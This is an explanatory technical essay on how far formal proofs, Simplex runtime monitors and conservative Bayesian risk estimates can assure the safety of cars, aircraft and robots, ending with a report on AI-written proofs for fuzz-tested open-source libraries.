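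In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the Fonseca study, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would give other techniques the same resources as proof. A team that spent years testing and reviewing a kernel as small as seL4 might also produce very reliable code. None of these studies made that comparison. Fonseca and colleagues did examine 555 serious bug reports from a single year for four widely used systems without proofs, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. But they warn against comparing this count directly with the count for the proved prototypes, because the unproved systems have far more features and users. The compiler study comes closest to a fair test because it tested all 11 compilers on the same kind of random programs, and its results favour proof.

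*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes that experts still disagree about whether proved software is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. There is even less evidence about physical machines. The HACMS tests, the bug studies and the seL4 proofs all concern what software does with data. Of the systems discussed here, only ACAS X has a published comparison between a proved model of physical motion and the decisions of a real product, and that model assumed perfect sensors and straight flight. None of these studies reports the hourly failure rate of a machine with a proof, the figure an airline or a railway would need.

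## Can a machine detect that its model no longer holds?

Tests before delivery can only sample the conditions that a machine will meet, but a program called a runtime monitor can compare measurements with the model's predictions while the machine operates. If the two disagree, a simpler program, the fallback controller, can take over. This works well against faulty control software, but less well when the physical world departs from the model, because the alarm may come after the machine can no longer recover.

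### A simple controller behind a complex one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved the slow program correct but can't verify the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any, and they set a time limit. A short check then determines whether the output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The result is therefore always correct, no matter how the fast sorting is done.

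A command to a physical machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. In Simplex, an unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a switch checks whether each command could take the machine out of the recoverable region. This region is the set of states from which a fallback controller can still keep the machine safe. If a command might take the machine outside it, the switch rejects the command and the fallback takes over. The switch allows all other commands, including poor ones.

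For a car whose fallback is to brake, the recoverable region is the invariant from the stop-sign proof, a gap of at least v²/2b. At 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 33.3 m. The switch has to act before the gap falls below this.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and was new with the aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

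According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the advanced controller can't corrupt the switch or the fallback, and that the fallback always runs on time and works despite every fault they have assumed possible. The switch may also return control to the advanced controller, as it does in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) once the system is safe and stable again.

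The recoverable region comes from a model, so it can be wrong too. If rain reduces the available braking to 3 m/s², the car at 20 m/s needs 66.7 m to stop, but the switch still allows it to come within 33.3 m of the obstacle.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) is a method for checking the model itself during operation. It starts from a proved safety formula, P → [α∗]Q, where α is one control decision followed by some physical motion.

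The paper's running example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least once every e seconds, the controller chooses a flow f between −1 and (m − x)/e. At the highest permitted flow, the tank is just full after e seconds, so it can't overflow before the next decision.

The safety proof is about every run of the model. A monitor needs to establish something different, that at least one run of the model could have led from the previous observation to the latest one. In differential dynamic logic, this is

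⟨α⟩(x = x⁺, f = f⁺, t = t⁺),

where ⟨α⟩ means "after at least one run of α" and the plus signs mark the latest values. This formula is hard to evaluate in a moving machine because it contains a differential equation and a free choice of flow. ModelPlex therefore tries to prove it in advance. The attempt can't succeed, since the truth of the formula depends on measurements that don't exist yet. But the proof rules remove the equation and the choice step by step, and what remains unproved is ordinary arithmetic:

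−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/e, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ e, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

These conditions are the monitor, and a further proof confirms that they imply the original formula. In every control cycle, the computer evaluates them on the two latest sets of measurements and switches to the fallback if any condition fails. *Slow Down, Move Over* points out that this approach does the difficult reasoning before operation, whereas methods that compute reachable sets on board have to do it while the machine moves.

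ModelPlex derives three monitors. In the examples below, the tank is full at 100 cm, the level is 90 cm and the controller decides every 2 seconds.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the model can explain the latest measurements | A flow of 4 cm/s should have raised the level to 98 cm, but the sensor reads 99 |
| Controller | Whether the model allows a command, before it takes effect | The program requests 7 cm/s, but the limit is 5 |
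| Prediction | Whether the system will still be safe at the next check if the plant departs from the model by up to a stated amount | The program requests 5 cm/s, but the pump may deliver 1 cm/s too much, so the level could reach 102 cm |

By the main theorem, the current state satisfies Q if the formula has a proof, the machine started in a state that satisfies P, and every pair of successive observations so far has satisfied the model monitor. The argument is by induction, since each successful check adds one step to a run of the model, and the formula's proof covers every run. The model only has to be shown to fit this run so far, not the machine in general.

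The theorem requires the observations to be accurate, or the model to allow for their errors. Anything the model treats as constant must also stay constant. The theorem covers only the moments when the computer takes measurements, so the tank could overflow and drain again between two readings without any alarm. The prediction monitor covers these intervals if the checks are never more than e seconds apart and the engineers know a limit on how far the plant can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer note that no controller could guarantee safety without such a limit. The limit is itself an assumption, which engineers have to support with tests or physical arguments.

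### Case studies and a real robot

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the water tank and for four systems that already had safety proofs. Monitors for the controllers were short, with 84 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations for a cruise control, 121 for a robot and 153 for a model of European train control. Monitors for whole models could be much longer, with 1,111 operations for the cruise control and 19,850 for a system that enforces speed limits. Both formulas were too large for the simplification software. Evaluating a monitor takes work proportional to its length, but proving it correct can take far more steps than the original safety proof. For the speed-limit system, the safety proof had 410 steps and the proof of the monitor had 64,311. Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor only for the water tank.

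In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a small wheeled robot. Their tool translates a verified model and its monitors into machine code and proves that the translation preserves the safety guarantee. The code stores each quantity as a pair of 32-bit whole numbers that enclose the true value. If rounding leaves the result of a check uncertain, the program treats the check as failed.

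The robot drove at up to 25 cm/s towards an obstacle 75 cm away. One control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the distance sensor, so the sensor limited the robot's reaction time more than the monitors did. The robot can travel 5.5 cm in 220 milliseconds, and the controller monitor let it keep driving only if at least that much space remained. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

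This is good evidence that a monitor can limit the harm from faulty software. The evidence about a faulty physical model is weaker. In simulations, the monitor detected hostile obstacles and large sensor errors, and the fallback braked. According to the paper's text, this kept the simulated robot safe, but according to the caption of the corresponding graph, the environment caused collisions. Bohrer and colleagues call the fallback "best-effort" in these cases because nobody can guarantee that it works once the physical assumptions have failed.

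*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) extended the approach to robots following curved paths in a realistic simulator. Its simple motion model included a tolerance, which was enough to make the monitors usable with several different controllers. The guarantee still depended on the plant assumptions and a collision-free plan.

### When the alarm comes too late

The car on the wet road starts to brake at 21 m/s with 36.75 m left, so it needs to slow at exactly 6 m/s², but the road allows only 3 m/s². After 0.2 seconds, the car should have slowed by 1.2 m/s but has slowed by only 0.6 m/s. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.3 m/s, errors in two readings can explain a difference of at most 0.6 m/s, so from this moment a monitor can be certain that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

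By then the car is moving at 20.4 m/s and has 32.6 m left. It would need to decelerate at 6.4 m/s² to stop. The monitor switches to the fallback, which is to brake as hard as possible, but the car is already doing that. It hits the obstacle at about 53 km/h, as it would have without a monitor. A better speedometer would not help, because the car was already too close when it began to brake. The train at Talerddig had the same problem, because its emergency brake was no stronger than the brake already in use.

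*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves two theorems that explain why software faults are easier to handle. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the command has not yet had any physical effect, so the fallback can replace it and the machine stays safe. The second theorem guarantees recovery from a model violation only if the fallback acts when the violation starts, but by the time the model monitor detects the violation, the machine has already moved. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model while the fallback is in control, which the car on the wet road would not do.

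An earlier estimate of friction would help. At 20 m/s on this road, the car has to start braking 66.7 m from the obstacle, almost a second before it reaches the 47 m point where the controller let it accelerate. A monitor that only measures braking has no data at that stage. Gentle braking earlier in the drive reveals little, since the car can brake at 1 m/s² whether the road allows a maximum of 3 m/s² or 6 m/s². The car would need other evidence, such as rain, temperature, wheel slip or a warning from a vehicle ahead.

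Engineers can also reverse the default. The controller could assume 3 m/s² and use a higher value only when there is good evidence of a dry road. If it then failed to recognise a dry road, the trip would take longer, but the mistake would not cause a crash.

A third option is a fallback proved safe under weaker assumptions. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how uncertain the plant's behaviour has become, and a fallback designed to tolerate a class of physical failures as well as software failures. The system switches to the fallback when the machine gets close to the edge of its safe region or when the monitor triggers the switch. Weaker assumptions leave the advanced controller less freedom. If the car's fallback has to work with braking of only 3 m/s², the switch at 20 m/s must happen with at least 66.7 m left, twice the distance needed with good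 brakes. Any fallback that relies on braking still needs some minimum grip.

### What monitors miss and what false alarms cost

A monitor often uses the same sensors as the controller. The distance sensor on Bohrer's robot typically detected about 94% of obstacles. When it misses one, the controller and the monitor both receive the same reading as they would in an empty corridor. A second kind of sensor can help, as it can with attacks on gyroscopes.

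Some assumptions are easy to check. The monitor that Mitsch and colleagues describe for ground robots compares an obstacle's measured speed with the maximum speed assumed in the proof. Other assumptions concern quantities that no sensor measures, such as the grip available under the tyres or how hard the driver in front could brake. The 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer deals with unmeasured quantities by drawing conclusions from how other quantities change over time.

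The comparison has to cover a long enough period. In the wet-road example, a monitor that compared only readings 0.05 seconds apart would find a difference of 0.15 m/s each time. Measurement errors can explain differences of up to 0.6 m/s, so the monitor would never raise an alarm, even though the brakes were working at half strength.

Wider tolerances prevent false alarms but delay real ones. Even a monitor that is wrong only once in a million checks gives a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving if it runs ten times a second. If the fallback is hard braking, each one could cause a rear-end collision. Bohrer and colleagues reduced the problem by having the monitor check only what the safety proof needs. Their robot's monitor requires the measured distance to an obstacle to be large enough, but not to match the prediction, so an obstacle that moves away causes no alarm.

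A poor description of the recoverable region also causes unnecessary interventions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several ways to decide when to switch. Checks that look one control period ahead need little computing power, but they are only as good as their certificates, and they intervene too early if those certificates cover too few states. Computing reachable sets on board takes more processing power. Safety filters, which adjust individual commands instead of changing controllers, can chatter, rapidly starting and stopping their interventions.

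Simplex also needs a safe fallback. A train can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft can't, so the 777's secondary controller has to be able to fly it. For medical devices, the right fallback depends on the treatment. A pump that gives painkillers when the patient presses a button, one of Sha's examples, can refuse further doses. An insulin pump can't stop for long if the patient depends on it, but continuing may also be dangerous if its glucose sensor has failed.

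### Monitoring learned components

Simplex suits a neural network that chooses actions, because the fallback and the switch need not depend on the network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to two systems that use deep learning. Engineers had to design a separate switching rule for each, so a monitor built for one machine can't be attached to another. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the fallback only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, not do everything the learned controller does. They also describe shielding, in which a program rejects or changes unsafe actions but leaves the learned controller in charge.

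A network that interprets camera images is harder to monitor, because a switch that relies on the network's list of obstacles misses any pedestrian the network misses. *Certified Control*, a 2020 proposal, argues that the classic runtime monitor is therefore not enough for autonomous vehicles. In its design, the main system sends a small trusted component authenticated sensor data and an argument that the planned action is safe. The trusted component checks the argument against the data. The main system can't alter the data without detection, so safety doesn't depend on the main system's perception software being right.

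*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also addresses perception. Like earlier Simplex designs for perception, it favours pairing different algorithms or kinds of sensor to reduce shared faults. It adds cooperation between the learned system and the safety system. An earlier attempt to avoid unnecessary fallbacks through communication between the two was limited to low-level control.

Monitors for learned components can also depend on statistical assumptions. Li and colleagues give the example of monitors that use conformal prediction, which sets limits on a network's errors from past data. Like the guarantees from conformance tests, these limits can fail when conditions change. If engineers calibrated the monitor in summer, the first snowfall could invalidate both the network's answers and the limits on its errors. A statistical test can detect such a change, but it needs enough observations to distinguish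 snow from a chance series of unusual images, and the car has to keep driving while the test collects them.

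## How much risk remains after a proof, and can it be measured?

Even a car with a proof, a well-tested model and a runtime monitor can crash. The chance of harm that remains after a proof has succeeded is the residual risk. It has four main sources:

- False assumptions, such as a braking rate that a wet road does not allow.
- A wrong specification, which the software can meet while the machine does something dangerous, as at Warsaw.
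- Errors in the trusted base, such as a bug in the proof checker, the compiler or the unproved code around the proved part.
- Random hardware faults, such as a broken wire or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

Random hardware faults are the easiest to quantify, because manufacturers can measure how often parts break. It is also reasonable to assume that two computers with separate housings and power supplies break independently. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, contrast this with software, which does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, but it fails at seemingly random times because only some inputs expose them. False assumptions and wrong specifications behave in much the same way. The lock on the reversers at Warsaw had always been part of the design, but it caused trouble only in an unusual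 combination of wind, rain and speed.

### Why testing cannot confirm very low rates

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how this requirement translates into a failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each of the 100 conditions may occur about once in 10⁹ hours, which gives the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

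The target still allows catastrophic failures if an aircraft type flies enough hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by 2014. If these flights averaged two hours, 100 failure conditions, each occurring at the target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would have caused about 12 catastrophic failures.

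The 3/n rule from the braking tests also works for time. If a machine's failure rate is constant, t hours without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/t. Confirming a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing would therefore take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 340 years, and nobody could change the design during that time.

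Butler and Finelli considered faster testing, which helps if a system rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can expect the first failure after little more than a year of testing, at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. For a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs a second, the same calculation gives over a million years.

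Another way to estimate the remaining risk is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers have removed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

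Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, the system then fails about once in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and two versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, 100 years of testing will probably show no joint failures, even though joint failures are hundreds of times more common than independence predicts.

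Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a system has run for x hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another x hours without failing is only about 50%. They also found that combining tests with evidence about the design and the quality of the engineering raised the reliability engineers could justify, but not to the levels the most critical systems require.

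### What a proof adds to the calculation

A proof covers billions of hours at once, as long as its assumptions are true. The accident rate from false assumptions is at most the sum, over all the assumptions, of

(how often the assumption fails) × (the chance that its failure causes an accident).

Suppose the assumption about road grip fails once in 100,000 hours of driving, and one failure in 100 causes an accident. The accident rate from this source alone is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ target. A more careful proof of the same theorem would not change this rate.

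A proof makes the remaining risk easier to measure. Confirming an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly takes 30 million hours without an accident. If the proof assumes a minimum level of grip, confirming that grip falls below that level at most once in 100,000 hours takes only 300,000 hours without a violation, which 1,000 cars can collect in 300 hours each. Engineers also have to confirm that no more than one violation in 100 causes an accident. Waiting for 300 violations on the road would again take 30 million hours, but engineers can flood a test track and produce 300 in a few weeks. The result is then only as good as the track's resemblance to the road, and the method works only for assumptions that someone has written down.

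Engineers could also be wrong about the whole safety argument. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, include this possibility in the estimate. If the claimed failure probability is q and the engineers have confidence p that the claim is right, the probability of an accident on the next flight is at most

p·q + (1 − p)·Q,

where Q is the worst probability they consider possible if the claim is wrong. For a claim of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence and Q = 10⁻³, this is about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so improving the claim from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make no practical difference.

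A separate argument for a weaker claim reduces the risk much more. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of newly certified aircraft models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 10⁻³. If the engineers can also show that the probability is at most 10⁻⁴ even when the main claim is wrong, the risk falls to about 10⁻⁵. For a car, a simple emergency brake can support such a backup claim if the brake does not depend on the assumption that failed.

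### The probability of perfection

One way to quantify the assurance a proof gives is to estimate how likely it is that a component has no dangerous design faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea for systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Their original example was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the system has to act. The backup system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

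Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two channels can underestimate how often both fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if the channels fail independently among the hard demands, they fail together on 1% of those, which is one in 10,000 of all demands.

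Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different quantity for the simple channel. They call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The derivation has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, because B always makes it safe. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
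2. An imperfect B might still work on this particular demand, but the calculation assumes the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. If p_A is known, this fact gives no further information about whether A will fail on a random demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. Engineers can support the 10⁻³ with a few thousand realistic tests, and the 10⁻² only requires them to be 99% sure that B is perfect.

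A valid proof is strong evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby also consider B's sensors and other physical parts when judging whether B is perfect. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for p_B, the probability that B is imperfect, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. One interpretation of p_B is the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for the same task.

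The assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and one mistake could make both worse. If both channels rely on the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs, both may fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if such a cause exists. The bound becomes approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which raises the total in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. UK assessors commonly reject claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any single system, because some doubt of this kind always remains.

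In 2005, a common cause disabled both the fuel control and the fuel alarm on an Airbus A340. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge had computed the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate device that monitored fuel levels could have warned the crew, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The common cause was a flawed test of whether a fuel computer was healthy.

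Suppose that A is a car's main driving software and B is a verified emergency brake. Both rely on the same tyres, so C includes the chance that the road is too slippery for either to stop the car. If that happens in one emergency stop in 10,000, C is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the 10⁻⁵ from the two programs. The emergency brake can also act when it shouldn't, a kind of risk that Littlewood and Rushby count separately.

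*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids estimating how the beliefs about the two channels are related. Assessors multiply the two bounds and add their doubts about each. If they are 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method leaves open how likely the system is to fail in the other 15% of cases.

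### Combining prior confidence with experience

A probability of perfection also helps predict a single system's reliability. A perfect system survives any number of demands, so if engineers are 90% sure that a system is perfect, its chance of surviving its whole life is at least 90%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, compare this with ordinary reliability figures. Without a probability of perfection, a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 demands requires a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per demand, which takes about 300,000 failure-free tests to confirm with 95% confidence.

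Passengers would also want to know how often the system might fail if it is not perfect. Bayesian inference can estimate this by combining earlier beliefs, called a prior, with what happens in operation. Normally, the prior has to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely know that much, and when the data contain few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer. To deal with this, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst prediction.

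For example, suppose an assessor gives a car's safety system a 50% chance of having no dangerous faults, and a fleet of these cars then operates for a year without a failure. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would get the fleet through a year without failing. The chance of another year without failure is

(0.5 + 0.5·s²) / (0.5 + 0.5·s).

The assessor doesn't know s, but the chance of another failure-free year is at least 83% whatever its value. If s is close to 1, even a faulty system almost never fails, and if s is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so this one is probably fault-free. The chance is lowest at s ≈ 0.41. With a prior confidence of 90%, the minimum is 97%. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that being uncertain about s can't lower the chance below these minimums.

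A prior that looks pessimistic can make the prediction too optimistic. If the assessor assumed that a faulty system fails on half of all demands, a few successes would seem to prove that the system was perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against choosing a pessimistic prior by intuition.

Rushby and colleagues argue that this reasoning explains how aircraft certification works in practice. About 1,000 test flights can't justify a prediction for the hundreds of millions of flights that a type may eventually make, but they can justify the first six months of service with a few aircraft if there is also high confidence that the software is fault-free. Those months then support a prediction for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. A single failure caused by a design fault invalidates the argument, because it shows that the software is not fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo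 regard this as an advantage, since engineers would normally withdraw and repair such a product.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, an ordinary statistical test needs 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues assume that the developer aimed for a rate ε that is 100 times lower, and that the assessor has confidence θ, before any road tests, that the car achieves it. The required number of miles is then approximately

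ln(19·(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε),

where p is the human rate and 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With θ = 0.9, for example because a simple and verified safety system backs up the learned software, the car needs 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million, more than with the ordinary test.

Prior confidence helps much less after a death. To support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death, the assessor with θ = 0.9 would need 3.9 billion miles. Under a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely before the test, 1.15 billion would be enough. Without further evidence, the assessor cannot claim a rate lower than ε, however many miles are driven.

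The car also needs more miles after a software update or a move to new surroundings. Suppose it has driven its 69 million miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs about 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply when the assessor is 99% or 80% sure that a software update is no worse than the old version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) suggests basing this confidence on a comparison of the driving situations in the two settings, such as winter and summer.

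These methods are conservative only about the quantities they leave unspecified. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points out that they usually assume demands are independent, and that even small departures from this can change the result significantly. Demands can be dependent because, for example, a car that meets one icy bend will probably meet another soon. The operating records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. If the log lists the monitor's errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms, the conclusions can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the log cautiously.

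### Are the priors just guesses?

The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the 50%, 90% or 99%. In the self-driving car example, changing θ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the required distance by 407 million miles, so a manufacturer has a strong incentive to choose a high value. Strigini and Povyakalo themselves doubt that experts are good at such estimates. Weather forecasters and bookmakers learn to judge probabilities because they find out every day whether they were right, but a software expert sees few comparable products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

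They reply in part that the conservative method requires much less from experts. An assessor has to defend one or two numbers instead of a complete curve, and can repeat the calculation with other numbers to see how much the conclusion depends on them. Anyone who treats a proved claim as certain has in effect chosen 100%, so refusing to choose a number doesn't remove the problem.

It is better to estimate the remaining risk from records than to guess it. Strigini (2023) proposes studying how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, starting with mature fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of a particular kind of fault, then comparing the answers with the history of such systems. Nobody can be certain that an old system was fault-free, but Strigini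 and Povyakalo show that a failure probability very close to zero works almost as well in the calculation as one of exactly zero.

This reply is convincing where there are many similar systems with long records. It is much weaker for a new kind of machine, such as a car whose perception depends on a neural network, because earlier systems' records may be weak evidence about it. When prior evidence is weak, more testing may not help either. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as failure-free runs accumulate, because a system that just misses its target would also be expected to produce them.

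### Assurance cases and standards

Engineers collect these arguments in an assurance case (or safety case), a structured document that connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. Each main claim rests on smaller claims about parts of the system, and these rest on tests, proofs or other evidence. In an approach called Assurance 2.0, engineers also record defeaters, specific reasons the argument might be wrong. The table shows how a small part of the case for the braking car might look.

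| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car does not hit stationary obstacles ahead |
| Evidence | A machine-checked proof and 1,000 braking tests |
| Assumption | The brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s² |
| Defeater | All the tests took place on dry roads |
| Response | Test on wet roads, or don't let the car drive itself in rain |

Writing down a defeater doesn't resolve it, but it gives a reviewer something specific to ask about. A safety case can also include statistics. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how to use conservative Bayesian inference with test miles, and requires the miles to come from the same software version that the claim is about.

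Aviation standards mostly avoid assigning a probability to software failure. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, developers get approval by meeting a set of objectives, 71 for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level that has any. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, allows them to use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. They must show that the proof method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. They still have to run tests on the target computer, because a proof about a program can't show that the hardware works as expected. DO-333 covers only software, so a proof about an aircraft's motion needs separate justification.

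Aviation's safety record suggests that this approach works well, but Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from a list of completed tasks. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, though, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

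The basic standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera that works as designed. It classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones, for example through long road tests and varied simulations. The standard therefore expects developers to reduce unforeseen conditions, but not to rule them out.

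UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but not a formal proof, and lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider. It also calls for manufacturers to keep checking the case once the product is in use, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For the braking car, an indicator could count how often the measured braking falls below 6 m/s² during an emergency stop. If the case allows for this in one emergency stop in 10,000 but it happens in one in 500 across the fleet, the manufacturer has to revise the assumption and the distance at which the car starts to brake.

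## Do AI systems that write proofs remove these limits?

Until recently, writing a proof for a safety case could take experts years. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs about widely used software, and some of these proofs were millions of lines long. This removes much of the effort, but someone still has to supply a correct specification and, for a physical system, an accurate model of the machine.

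### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Each library's proof averages almost 1.5 million lines, compared with about 200,000 for the whole proof of the seL4 kernel.

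The libraries came with something close to a specification, because they belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. For each test, a programmer has written an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's data to the library. To turn such a test into a theorem, one replaces "every input the fuzzer tried" with "every input":

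for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when given x.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second would test about 3 × 10¹³ in a year, a number with 14 digits. This gap matters in practice, since Anthropic says Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

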